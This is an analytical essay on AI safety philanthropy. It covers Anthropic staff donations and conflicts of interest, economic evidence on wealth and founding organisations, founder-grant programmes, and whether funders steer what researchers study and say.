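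Money can also reach a recipient through a funder that the rules don't cover. Tarbell publishes Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient. Coefficient's main donors invested in Anthropic's first round. The engineer's gift might be acceptable if it went through Coefficient first.

### Why the gifts might be harmless

Defenders of these gifts point out that many of Anthropic's staff worried about AI before they had money. Amodei, co-founder Jack Clark and the philosopher Amanda Askell, who works there, have publicly promised at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined. Such donors may well want to hear bad news about their employer, but they chose to work there, presumably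 because they thought it was doing more good than harm, and they may sincerely prefer reviewers who agree. Transformer's article makes the same point about the reviewers, many of whom already share the outlook of Anthropic's staff.

A second defence is that gifts are irrevocable. Once shares are in a donor-advised fund, the employee can't reclaim them because of an unfavourable report. This protects grants already paid, but the employee still advises on the next one, and a nonprofit with salaries to pay cares about renewal. The founders' promises lack even this protection because they are still revocable.

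Pooled funds separate donor and grantee the most. An employee who gives to a Coefficient fund lets its staff choose the grants, and the grantee may never know whose money it received. Longview offers similar services. Anthropic and OpenAI are both named backers of the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million at the British government's AI Security Institute.

Pooling donations has the drawback of concentrating decisions. If staff gave $1 billion a year through Coefficient, its grantees would be well insulated from Anthropic but even more dependent on Coefficient. If the same staff gave individually, the field would have hundreds of new decision-makers, each with a personal interest in one laboratory. Employees could partly address these problems by using several pooled funds, or by giving to groups that don't assess their employer.

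### Who expects the money

Organisations that make safety easier for laboratories seem likely to gain most from these donors. Karnofsky has argued for measures that help companies reduce risk without slowing down, and Transformer expects money for evaluations, alignment research and practical governance plans. METR does the kind of evaluation these donors value, but its funding rules would prevent it from accepting some of their money. Competitors with looser rules could accept the donations and grow faster.

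Groups that want to stop or sharply limit frontier development expect little of this money. Transformer names PauseAI, MIRI and Evitable as unlikely to receive much. Holly Elmore has complained that Coefficient refuses to fund PauseAI US for Anthropic's sake. If laboratory staff gave through Coefficient, such a refusal would also cut the group off from their money. Groups that campaign for less regulation, such as the Abundance Institute, are unlikely to benefit either.

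Much of the competition comes from outside AI. Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July 2026, partly because it expected far more donors for such work. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has arranged a larger supply of the $15 mobile phones its recipients need. Cameron Meyer Shorb, director of the Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on wild animal welfare, expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal causes. Anthropic employees had also given $401,250 by March 2026 to the campaigns of four politicians who support AI safety rules.

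### Payments by late November 2026

The public record shows hardly any payments from the newly listed shares. Faisal wrote two days after the listing that Anthropic's fund, the staff pledges and the company match had not yet given anything. Some employees had probably moved shares or money from the tender offer into donor-advised funds, but such funds can hide who gave what. Three days later, Faisal reported in *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (2026) that the amounts, timing and recipients of the founders' gifts were still undecided.

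The gifts that had become public were for causes other than AI safety. Anthropic gave San Francisco $50 million, which did not come from the Public Benefit Fund. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at least one co-founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children. UA.News describes $200 million for research on AI and workers as the fund's first commitment, but Anthropic says it promised that money before it created the fund.

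## Who can afford to found an organisation

Anthropic's staff could also use their shares to start organisations. How many will do so depends partly on why richer people start more businesses than poorer people, which economists have debated for decades. Richer people may start more because they can pay for the early months, or because the advantages that made them rich, such as ability, confidence or useful acquaintances, also make them likely to found something.

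If money explains why some people start organisations and others don't, a modest grant to someone like Ben, the invented founder with no savings, creates an organisation that would not otherwise exist. But if personal traits explain it, many grants go to people who would have found the money anyway.

### A model of the founder's limit

Evans and Jovanovic (1989), in *An Estimated Model of Entrepreneurial Choice under Liquidity Constraints*, set out the standard argument that personal wealth limits who can start a business. In their model, a person chooses between a job and a business. They can put their own wealth into the business and borrow more, but lenders will only lend up to a fixed multiple of that wealth.

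| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| z | The person's wealth at the start | varies |
| λ | The most they can invest, as a multiple of their wealth | 1.44 |
| k | The capital they invest, which cannot exceed λz | varies |
| θ | Their ability as an entrepreneur | 400 |
| α | How much extra capital adds to earnings, between 0 and 1 | 0.5 |
| r | One plus the interest rate | 1 |
| w | What they would earn in a job | $30,000 |

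The business is expected to bring in θkᵅ, though luck moves the actual result up or down. The capital costs rk, because the founder either pays interest on a loan or gives up interest on savings. The person therefore founds the business if θkᵅ − rk is more than w. If there were no limit on borrowing, the best amount to invest would be (θα/r)^(1/(1 − α)), which in the example is 200², or $40,000.

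Three people now have the same idea and the same ability, but different savings.

| Wealth | Most they can invest | What they invest | Expected income from the business | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $43,200 | $40,000 | $40,000 | Founds it at the best size |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $14,400 | $33,600 | Founds it, but too small |
| $5,000 | $7,200 | $7,200 | about $26,700 | Keeps the job |

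The person with $5,000 would have earned $10,000 more than their wage if they could have borrowed freely. The cut-off is about $6,900 in wealth, which is enough to invest $10,000 and earn the same as the wage.

Evans and Jovanovic estimated λ, the multiple of his wealth that a founder can invest, using an American survey of young men. They followed 1,443 white men who had jobs in 1976 and checked who was self-employed two years later. Their best estimate was 1.44, so a man with $10,000 could invest up to $14,400. They calculated that without this limit, 5.1% of the men would have become self-employed instead of 3.8%. Wealth didn't seem to be a stand-in for talent, because the estimated link between wealth and entrepreneurial ability was negative. Richer men's new businesses also earned more in 1978, but that advantage had gone by 1981, and it should have lasted if it came from talent.

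The estimate rests on only 59 men who became self-employed, and the economists called their figures "merely suggestive". The limit was also mild for most of them. A man with typical savings and high ability was $68 short of the $8,603 he would ideally have invested. Only men of the very highest ability were far short, with about half of what they needed.

With λ at 1.44, a founder would need a fortune of about $694 million to pay for a $1 billion training run. The model leaves out the sale of shares, which matters more for AI laboratories than borrowing does. Evans and Jovanovic presented their result as support for the economist Frank Knight, who thought founders had to bear most of the risk themselves. Joseph Schumpeter thought a founder with a good idea could usually find a capitalist to bear it. Liang Wenfeng fits Knight's account and Demis Hassabis fits Schumpeter's, although Hassabis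 had to sell nearly half of DeepMind to his first investors.

### Rich, but only the very rich

Erik Hurst and Annamaria Lusardi challenged the model in *Liquidity Constraints, Household Wealth, and Entrepreneurship* (2004), using a long-running survey of American households. If lack of money stopped people from founding businesses, the chance of starting one should rise steadily with household wealth. They found that it was roughly flat up to the 95th percentile of wealth and rose only among the richest 5%. This is consistent with lack of money holding few people back, since most small businesses cost little to start.

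They also looked at inheritances, which earlier economists had treated as a clean test of the effect of wealth because heirs get money without earning it. People who had inherited were more likely to start a business, but so were people who would inherit only later. A future inheritance can't fund a business today, so the link must partly reflect family background. Households in regions where house prices had risen sharply were no more likely than others to start businesses.

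The flat relationship between wealth and founding rates may, however, partly reflect people who have just lost a job. They tend to have less wealth, and they often try working for themselves because they give up no wage to do it, which raises the founding rate among poorer households. When other economists separated people who had lost a job from people who hadn't, they found less support for a flat relationship in either group.

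Lee (2017), in *On the Relationship between Household Wealth and Entrepreneurship*, noted that a substantial number of people who start businesses have debts greater than their assets. In the original model, they couldn't invest anything, so Lee let founders borrow on credit as well. In the revised model, wealth no longer affected who started a business, but founders still invested much less than they should have. The person with $10,000 in the example does start a business, but it is too small.

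### People who got money by luck

Lotteries give a better test than inheritances because winners don't differ from other players in talent or family. In *Liquidity Constraints, Cash Windfalls, and Entrepreneurship*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) linked Taiwanese lottery winners to the business register. They compared winners of large prizes with winners of small ones, and people who had already won with people who would win later. Among people who had never owned a business, a prize of more than 1.5 million Taiwan dollars (about $50,000) raised the chance of starting one by 1.5 percentage points.

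An earlier version of the paper (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler comparison, between 2,789 households that won large prizes and about 1.2 million that won less than $500. It produced the same 1.5 points, so the result doesn't seem to depend on the choice of comparison group.

In the newer version, the winners who responded had high earnings but no savings they could easily spend. They mostly set up incorporated companies rather than working for themselves informally. Their situation resembles that of Ben and of many young researchers who earn good salaries but have saved little.

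The effect is real but small. If a donor gave $50,000 each to 1,000 people chosen at random, the Taiwanese rate implies that about 15 more of them would start a business, at a cost of more than $3 million per extra business. Grantmakers do far better because they fund only people with a plan, but they have to decide whose plan to believe, which again raises the problem of whom they know.

Other windfalls point the same way, with some complications:

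- In Canada, d'Astous, Mikhed and colleagues (2025), in *The Opposing Effects of Wealth on Younger and Older Entrepreneurs*, started from about 80,000 lottery wins in one province and matched the winners to tax records. Each extra $100,000 made winners under 55 more likely to own an incorporated business, by 1.5 points on a base of 13%. Winners aged 55 to 64 became 2.3 points less likely to own one, and many retired. The younger winners' companies did not grow faster.
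- In the United States, drilling for shale gas in Texas brought sudden payments to people who owned rights to the gas, often because their ancestors had settled there. Bellon, Cookson and colleagues (2020), in *Personal Wealth and Self-Employment*, point out that these owners lived in all 50 states, so a local boom can't explain what they did. In the published version, Bellon, Cookson and colleagues (2021), in *Personal Wealth, Self-Employment, and Business Ownership*, found that large payments raised the rate of business formation by 0.8 to 2.1 points. They didn't lead employees to become self-employed, but they did help people who already worked for themselves to carry on for longer.
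- In Spain, the Christmas lottery concentrates its prizes in one province, which on average receives almost 6% of its yearly output. *How Do Cash Windfalls Affect Entrepreneurship* reports that more people in the winning province start firms. Whether owners expand an existing firm depends more on the opportunities around them than on their own money.

Together these studies suggest that money affects whether people start a business, but that a lack of money is not the main obstacle, since receiving a large sum leads at most 3 in 100 people to start one. The evidence is mostly about shops, services and small companies. A $50,000 prize is close to what a new safety nonprofit needs for its pilot, but it would not be enough to train a competitive model.

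### Whom investors know

Founders without money need someone else to fund them, and investors see only some of the people who want funding. *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (2020), by Paul Gompers, Will Gornall and colleagues, reports a survey of 885 venture capitalists. About 30% of their deals came through professional contacts, another 20% through other investors, and nearly 30% from their own searches. Only about 10% came from founders who approached them without an introduction. More of them named the team than the product or the market as the most important factor in choosing a company.

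Jon Garfinkel, Erik Mayer and colleagues found in *Alumni Networks in Venture Capital Financing* that investors also favoured founders from their own university, and that roughly a third of American venture deals joined a founder and an investor who had attended the same one. The connected companies did better afterwards, which suggests that investors know something useful about people from their old university, though the connection itself may also have helped, for instance by bringing later investors. Either way, an equally good founder from a university with few alumni in venture capital has a harder time raising money.

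Several AI founders reached funders through people they knew. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Peter Thiel. The Amodeis knew Holden Karnofsky, and through him the donors around Open Philanthropy, well before they started Anthropic. Employers, like schools, connect founders with investors. Someone who has worked at OpenAI has former colleagues who invest, and other investors can ask those colleagues what the person is like.

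### The founders compared

The table compares the main cases. The wait is the time from founding to the first large sum the organisation is known to have received or announced.

| Organisation | Main founders' money beforehand | Previous work | First large sum | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2000 | Brian Atkins had sold an internet business; Yudkowsky had no fortune | Yudkowsky was 20 and had no degree | Atkins's own money | None |
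| DeepMind, 2010 | Too little to pay for a laboratory | Neuroscience and video games (Hassabis); University College London (Legg) | $2.3 million from Founders Fund | Under a year |
| OpenAI, 2015 | Elon Musk was a billionaire | Tesla and SpaceX (Musk); Y Combinator (Altman) | Gifts, $13.8 million in 2016 | None |
| Anthropic, 2021 | No fortune | OpenAI | $124 million from Jaan Tallinn and others | About five months |
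| Apollo Research, 2023 | Not public | Machine learning research; Conjecture | Grants, including from Open Philanthropy | Not public |
| DeepSeek, 2023 | Liang owned a hedge fund | High-Flyer | High-Flyer's research budget | None |
| xAI, 2023 | Musk was among the richest people in the world | Tesla and SpaceX | About $135 million from investors | Under a year |
| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | Ilya Sutskever had earned $1.9 million at OpenAI in 2016 alone | OpenAI | $1 billion from investors | Three months |

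MIRI, OpenAI and DeepSeek had money from the start because each had a rich founder. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, lacked most of the usual advantages. He had no degree and no employer to vouch for him, but he had a co-founder who could pay.

Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence needed only months to raise money, but that count leaves out the earlier work that convinced investors. Their founders did that work at OpenAI, which paid their salaries and supplied the computers. Hassabis had no such employer, and he spent a year just preparing to meet Thiel, which isn't counted in his wait for funding either. A job at a frontier laboratory can therefore replace savings by funding a founder's pilot work, though the employer usually owns the results and the employee has to be good enough to get hired.

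### What each barrier lets through

Unpaid months at the start favour people with savings, low rent, a working partner or no children. These circumstances are weak evidence of whether someone can run a research organisation.

A research reputation is better evidence of ability, but founders can earn the most persuasive kind only at the very few institutions with enough computing power for large experiments. Founders who rely on their reputation therefore tend to come from existing laboratories, and they bring similar ideas about what is worth building. Some do disagree, as Yann LeCun and David Silver did when they left to pursue different methods, but they have usually worked at these laboratories for years.

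Venture funds depend on a few enormous successes, so they favour founders who can honestly describe how their organisation could become one. Someone who wants to run a careful institute of 15 people has to look for donors instead.

Donors favour people they trust, and in a small field trust often depends on having met. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a tiny number of advisers find and vet projects and headhunt founders for new ones. Most of the money also goes out without a general application, so a founder who is a stranger to the people directing it may never come to their notice. Only six of the 13 funders in Manifund's list accept general applications, and those six are expected to give $142 million in 2026, about 8% of the $1.85 billion total. Coefficient Giving is not among them, although it runs open calls on particular subjects.

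The grantmakers defend their reliance on introductions by arguing that it saves time and that misjudging people does a lot of damage. Sam Bankman-Fried's case weakens this defence, because he was very well connected.

### Programmes that pay people to found

Several funders now try to find founders instead of waiting for them. The largest effort is Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, which opened in September 2026. It is looking for what it calls "philanthropic founders", people who would build an organisation from nothing for the public good and who care more about solving big problems than about large profits. Its funding comes in three sizes:

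| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million |
| Scale | $20 million to more than $200 million |

The smallest amount would have covered Ben's living costs for more than three years. Anybody can express interest, and there is no deadline. Coefficient automatically removes submissions that are unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI or appear to be written by AI. It also publishes a list of organisations it would like somebody to start.

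Coefficient supplements the open call with talent scouts, a bounty for people who refer a successful founder, and pitch days run with other organisations. Scouts and referrals will bring in people the staff have never met, but mostly ones their acquaintances know. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking also wrote that many people could do more good by starting their own projects, "especially among staff currently working at frontier AI companies", according to Coefficient Giving. Staff at these companies are among the easiest founders to vet and among the few who could already get a meeting with an investor.

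BlueDot Impact makes smaller grants, with seed grants of up to $200,000, the bottom of Tailwind's range. It decides on seed grants in about four weeks and offers to introduce the recipients to Coefficient and Longview. It also gives rapid grants of up to $20,000, which it decides on in five days on average after a 15-minute application. By 1 November 2026 it had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, not counting seed grants. The average was about $7,200, enough for a workshop or a month or two of work but not for an organisation.

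BlueDot's Incubator Week is closer to the programmes that technology start-ups attend. Participants spend five days in San Francisco at BlueDot's expense, and BlueDot offers up to $200,000 to those whose pitch it backs. It pays within two weeks if they make good progress. The 50 past participants have raised more than $10 million from others, an average of over $200,000 each, though a few of them probably raised most of it. In October BlueDot and Entrepreneurs First, which helps people start companies, announced another programme, Fulcrum. It begins with a seven-day challenge that people can do from home, which makes it easier to start for those who can't travel.

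Halcyon Futures approaches individuals earlier. It offers up to $500,000 to people changing careers and up to $3 million to start a nonprofit, and it also makes venture investments. It says it has helped to launch 30 organisations and companies, which have since raised $500 million, an average of nearly $17 million each. It also reports 200 career changes. Manifund could find no way to apply except by email, so the people Halcyon supports probably already knew of it.

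### Who gets in

These figures count grants and dollars. Manifund's bulletin, which collects most of what the programmes publish, does not break down recipients by country, degree or previous contact with the funder. The programmes may keep such records privately.

The evidence on who can afford to found an organisation is partial. Incubator Week takes place in San Francisco, where BlueDot moved its headquarters in 2026. Expenses are covered, but getting an American visa can still be difficult. A $5 million fund from the AI training-data company Mercor accepts only applicants in the United States and Britain. The German GTR AI Safety Fund has no geographic limit and accepts people at any career stage.

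Degrees and personal connections are even harder to trace. The Future Fund's 2022 open call was meant to reach people the funders didn't already know, but it mostly didn't, so a network can exclude people even when nobody intends it.

Acceptance rates are available for only a few programmes. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which pays for work on AI systems that accept correction, gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that more than 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had already received a fast grant from one of its speculators, a group of about 40 people. An applicant's best hope was therefore to convince one of them first.

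### The people nobody counts

Company registers, press reports and funders' lists include founders but not people who had an idea and kept their job. The comparison of founders above has the same gap, because it contains nobody who ran out of savings after six months or never got a reply from a donor. It can show that MIRI, OpenAI and DeepSeek each had a rich founder, but not how many people with equally good plans and no wealthy backer gave up.

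Suppose 100 people could each run a good safety organisation, but only 20 of them have savings. If ten of those 20 start one and none of the other 80 do, all the founders will have savings. Someone looking only at the founders might conclude that having savings makes people good founders, even though the other 80 could also have run good organisations. They would see the same ten founders if the other 80 had never wanted to start an organisation.

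Success figures for founder programmes have a related weakness. Halcyon's 30 organisations may have raised $500 million because of Halcyon's help, or Halcyon may have picked people who would have raised it anyway. A funder could learn more by choosing at random among borderline applications, then following up both the funded and the rejected applicants. The Taiwanese lottery created a similar comparison by accident. A funder could at least ask rejected applicants a year later what they were doing.

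Anthropic's staff may provide a rough test of whether a lack of cash holds back would-be founders. Many of them are well paid but own shares that they cannot sell until spring 2027. If cash is the obstacle, more of them should leave to start organisations once they can sell. Buyers struggled to find willing sellers in Anthropic's tender offer in February 2026, which suggests that few staff were waiting for the money. However, some may have expected a better price later, and anyone who had already left to start an organisation would not have been among the staff asked.

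## Whether funders steer what is studied and said

A founder who takes a donor's money may end up studying what the donor cares about and keeping quiet about the donor's mistakes. Critics of AI funding often make this complaint, which can describe three different effects that each need separate evidence.

Selection happens when a funder picks people who already share the funder's views. Suppose 100 researchers want to work on AI risk, and 30 think the main danger is that AI will escape human control. A funder who agrees with them supports 20 of the 30 and 5 of the other 70. Four-fifths of the funded researchers then work on loss of control, although nobody has changed their mind. An investigator could detect selection by comparing the views that successful and rejected applicants held before the funder decided.

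Funders steer grantees when their money changes what grantees study or say. The best evidence would come from comparing grantees' work before and after a grant with the work of applicants who narrowly missed one over the same period.

Silencing happens when grantees, or people who hope to become grantees, hold back criticism. It is the hardest form of influence to detect because the criticism is never published. An investigator could look for internal documents, interview researchers in confidence, or check whether critics lose funding more often than equally good colleagues.

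Funders sometimes steer openly. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI gave Holden Karnofsky a board seat so that he could press for more work on safety. Most people who worry about AI would welcome that, so critics of funders' influence have a stronger case when it is hidden or serves the funder at the public's expense.

### The comparison with tobacco

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. In 1954, as evidence grew that smoking caused lung cancer, American cigarette makers promised in newspaper advertisements to cooperate with health researchers. By 1986 their research council said it had spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The people in charge of it were usually lawyers, and they rejected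 proposals that accepted that nicotine was addictive. The industry did, however, pay for research on whether keeping pet birds caused lung cancer.

Abdalla and Abdalla identify four aims behind the companies' spending: to look responsible, to influence universities' decisions, to influence the questions individual scientists asked, and to find sympathetic academics who would speak for them. They argue that technology companies also began funding research on AI ethics when their public image was getting worse, and that this money can serve the same four aims.

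Some of their examples show direct influence. Imperial Tobacco stopped funding an annual conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty after students there helped to get a pharmacy chain charged with selling tobacco to a minor. Leaked documents also show Google telling its scientists to "strike a positive tone", although they were its employees.

Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley and recorded whether each had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 companies, including OpenAI.

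| Professors | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Funded, as a share of known cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% |
| At least one paper on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% |

Among professors whose funding is known, companies funded 58% of those who wrote about ethics, the same share as among AI professors in general (the row above), so these figures give no sign that companies singled out potential critics. Funding was unknown for 16 of the ethics professors. If none of them had company money, the true figure would be 39%, and if all of them had, it would be 71%. When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted PhD funding and past jobs, including internships, 32 of 33 ethics authors had a company tie.

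None of these counts compares what funded and unfunded professors wrote, so they measure the opportunity for influence but not its effect. Abdalla and Abdalla accept that they cannot prove intent, since historians know what the tobacco companies intended only because lawsuits exposed the companies' files. They think repeated friendly contact biases people anyway.

*Musk v. OpenAI* has since made some files of this kind public. They show that Elon Musk halted his donations until his co-founders committed to the laboratory. He was trying to steer OpenAI, but the dispute was about who would control it, and the emails don't show him asking for a particular research result.

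### Dependence on computing power

Researchers can depend on a company without receiving a grant from it. In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Whittaker (2021) argues that the celebrated advances in AI came mainly from concentrated data and computing power rather than new scientific ideas. Because a few corporations own these resources, universities that want to work on modern AI depend on those corporations, which gives the companies influence over what researchers study. Whittaker argues that companies use this position to punish dissent and to fund and promote their weakest critics. Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research* reports that she compares the companies' influence with the influence the American military once had over science.

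The early steps of Whittaker's argument are well supported. According to *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), industry's models were on average 29 times bigger than academic ones in 2021. OpenAI's history is further evidence, because its founders gave up relying on donations when they saw what large experiments would cost. The argument also covers cases that a count of grants would miss. METR, for example, takes no money from laboratories but could not do its job without access to their models.

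A shortage of computing power limits the questions academics can answer more than it limits what they can say. A professor without thousands of chips cannot train a frontier model but can still publish criticism of the companies that do. Academics can also study open models, such as DeepSeek's, without permission.

The claim about weak critics is also difficult to test. A company can appear to co-opt a critic by funding them, or to punish them by refusing. Distinguishing either from an ordinary grant decision would require comparing the critic's work before and after it.

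### A community with shared beliefs

Other critics focus on the donors and researchers who worry about catastrophic risk. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* examines how AI safety became a community with its own values and ways of deciding what is true, by studying its web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions. The paper concludes that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future merged into one community, and that recruitment and research reinforce each other. For example, a student might read the books, join the forum, take the career advice and then help to write the next papers.

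The paper treats money as a supporting factor. It says that many of the FTX Future Fund's grants strengthened these communities and widened their influence. The four-part study describes how the community recruits and persuades people, but has no comparison group. Many academic fields have conferences, prizes and senior people who advise the young, and also tend to hire those who share their assumptions.

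Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, give a more sympathetic history but find some of the same features. They describe a culture rooted in transhumanism (the hope that technology will take people beyond present human limits), online groups devoted to clear reasoning, and effective altruism. They say the field's close relationship with major donors helps explain its rise, and that its culture is partly responsible for the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". They also report the criticism that few members of the field's two pioneering institutes, MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had a background in technical AI research.

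Timnit Gebru and Torres make the broadest argument, in a 2024 paper. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they wanted to explain why building artificial general intelligence became a dominant goal in AI. TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping ideologies, from transhumanism to longtermism.

They argue that these ideologies supply much of the motive for building AGI, that the ideologies descend from the eugenics movement of the twentieth century, and that the movement's discriminatory attitudes survive among the people pursuing AGI. They conclude that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which it is possible to work out safety procedures.

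This is an argument about the history of ideas, and it doesn't measure what any grant changed. Someone could also accept the history and still think that uncontrolled AI is dangerous, because an idea's origins don't determine whether it is true. In a summary of the paper, Globaia cautions that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views, and that many people working on AI are unaware of the connection.

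DeepSeek also counts against the first premise. Liang Wenfeng pursued AGI with a Chinese hedge fund's money and, by his own account, mostly out of curiosity, so the goal can evidently attract people who have little to do with Californian or Oxford philosophy. But the paper's point about accountability doesn't depend on where the goal came from, and it applies to any laboratory that cites safety as a reason for outsiders to trust it.

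### The replies

Defenders of AI safety's donors answer that researchers influenced the donors. MIRI was nine years old when Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays persuaded Jaan Tallinn, and Open Philanthropy made its first AI grants six years after that. The first researchers can't have adopted their views to please donors who did not yet hold them. This is a good answer to the charge that donors steered researchers, at least for the founding generation, but it doesn't address the charge that donors select researchers who already share their views. Someone who enters the field today may also meet the donors' views in a training programme, at a conference and on the grant form.

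Another reply is that grantees disagree in public, sometimes with their funders. Transformer published PauseAI US's complaint against Coefficient Giving, which is Transformer's main funder. It has also published *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, which suggests that safety researchers lost some of academia's strengths when they built their own intellectual world. Oliver Habryka has criticised Open Philanthropy under his own name for years.

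These cases show that not everyone stays silent, but they cannot show how many people do. At least one person, John Wentworth, lost a recommended grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund over his public statements. One case does not establish a pattern, and his statements may have had nothing to do with the fund, but the loss could still make other applicants more careful about what they say.

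Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, quoted in Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications. Their argument appeared in the introduction to a special issue of *First Monday*, a journal outside computer science.

The last reply is that the work would hardly exist without these funders. Coefficient's chief executive says this about Redwood Research, and he is very probably right. It is a fair answer to the claim that donors corrupted an independent field. But it also makes the funders' choices more important, because if only one donor will pay for a line of research, that donor's opinion decides whether anybody does it.

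### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

Economists have measured steering more directly in medicine. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sometimes invites proposals on a topic it has chosen. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these calls to estimate how willing scientists are to change research topics for money. He looked at how closely each call resembled a scientist's earlier work, how much money it offered, and whether the scientist applied.

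Larger budgets attracted more applicants, but similarity mattered far more. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the effect of being among the closest 1% of matches was roughly 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile.

A 2018 draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that a funder had to offer four times as much money, an extra $1 million a year, to move a scientist by one standard deviation. Myers called this a qualitatively small difference. The estimate implies a starting point of about $333,000 a year. The published abstract omits these figures and states that a small change takes a substantial amount of money, though the extra cost may be worth paying because the scientists who pursue targeted grants seem to be more productive.

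If this holds for AI safety, donors influence research less than critics fear, at least when they fund established researchers. Redwood's history fits this. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field based on a dataset of 323 events, lists $20.1 million in grants from Open Philanthropy to Redwood in 2021 and 2022. By 2023, Redwood had a formal research agenda on AI control, its best-known subject. Open Philanthropy seems to have funded people it trusted and let them find their topic.

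There is reason to expect more steering in AI safety than at the NIH, however. NIH scientists had laboratories, staff and reputations tied to their old subjects, while many people entering AI safety are students or engineers who have not yet specialised. At the 2018 price, a donor with $10 million could slightly shift the research of ten established scientists for a year. The same sum would pay 100 newcomers $100,000 each, and the donor could choose what they learned first.

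The other reason is the lack of alternative funding. A medical researcher who ignores one NIH call for proposals can still apply for ordinary NIH funding, but a safety nonprofit with one large funder may have to change topics or close.

### When the sponsor sells the product

The best evidence on how funding affects results comes from drugs and medical devices. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers comparing studies funded by manufacturers with studies funded by others. The manufacturers' studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of independent studies found that a product worked, about 64% of manufacturers' studies would. If half reached a favourable conclusion, about 67% of manufacturers' studies would. Cochrane rates the evidence as moderate quality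 for results and low quality for conclusions.

The usual signs of bad research did not explain the gap. Company studies did about as well as others on most checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment).

Selection might explain some of it, since a company may pay for trials only of drugs it expects to succeed. But selection can't easily explain why the written conclusions in company studies matched the results less often and described the data too favourably.

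A newer study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, finds a similar difference among trials with some industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor's product in 279 of 303 trials (92%) that industry paid for alone, and in 85 of 106 (80%) that also had other funders. These trials are not typical, because highly cited trials are more likely to report a success.

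How far this applies to AI depends on how the bias arises. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (Sismondo, 2021) argues that it comes mostly from companies' direct control of research. About 70% to 75% of the industry's spending on trials goes to contract research firms, and little goes to independent scientists as grants. Companies choose the dose and the comparison drug, analyse the data, often hire ghostwriters to draft the article, and are less likely to publish trials that fail.

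The closest match in AI to the drug companies is a laboratory that tests its own model and writes its own report, followed by an outside tester whose client sets the terms. Cochrane's figures are a good reason to discount favourable results in both cases, although nobody should apply the 1.27 itself to AI. A foundation that gives general support, does not ask to see drafts and sells no product is much less like a drug company. Moskovitz and Tuna's stake in Anthropic makes the resemblance slightly closer, as do gifts from laboratory staff, which METR and some others restrict for that reason.

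### Where the AI safety grants went

*A genealogy of AI safety* is the most detailed recent attempt to sort the field's grants by topic. It covers about $764 million of individual grants from every kind of funder, up to June 2026, and uses the number of papers on the website arXiv as a measure of researchers' interest.

Field-building, which covers training, fellowships and new institutions, received the most, at $326.1 million or 43%. Part of that is a British government programme, now the AI Security Institute. Excluding all $159 million that the dataset credits to the institute would still leave about $167 million for field-building. Donors have therefore spent heavily on newcomers, whom Myers's results suggest take the least money to steer.

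Interpretability received only about $1 million in the same dataset, yet the number of papers on it per year rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. Laboratories and investors paid for much of this work, including Goodfire's. Donors evidently have little control over a topic that companies also want to fund.

The reverse happened in agent foundations, the abstract theory of ideal reasoners that MIRI pioneered. The dataset's author says the topic faded because it stopped convincing donors. But MIRI announced about $20 million in gifts in 2021 and still gave up research for communications and policy in 2024. Researchers' loss of confidence explains this change better than a shortage of money.

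The dataset has large gaps. Its total for all funders from 2024 to mid-2026 is about $335 million, while Coefficient's own AI list shows $324 million for 2025 alone. The claim that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 is therefore doubtful, and the true figure for interpretability may be much higher than $1 million. The reported 46-fold rise in governance grants, from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, also seems to leave out the $55 million that Open Philanthropy gave in 2019 to found a policy centre at Georgetown University. arXiv is also a poor measure of interest in governance, because policy researchers often publish elsewhere.

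### Taste or quality

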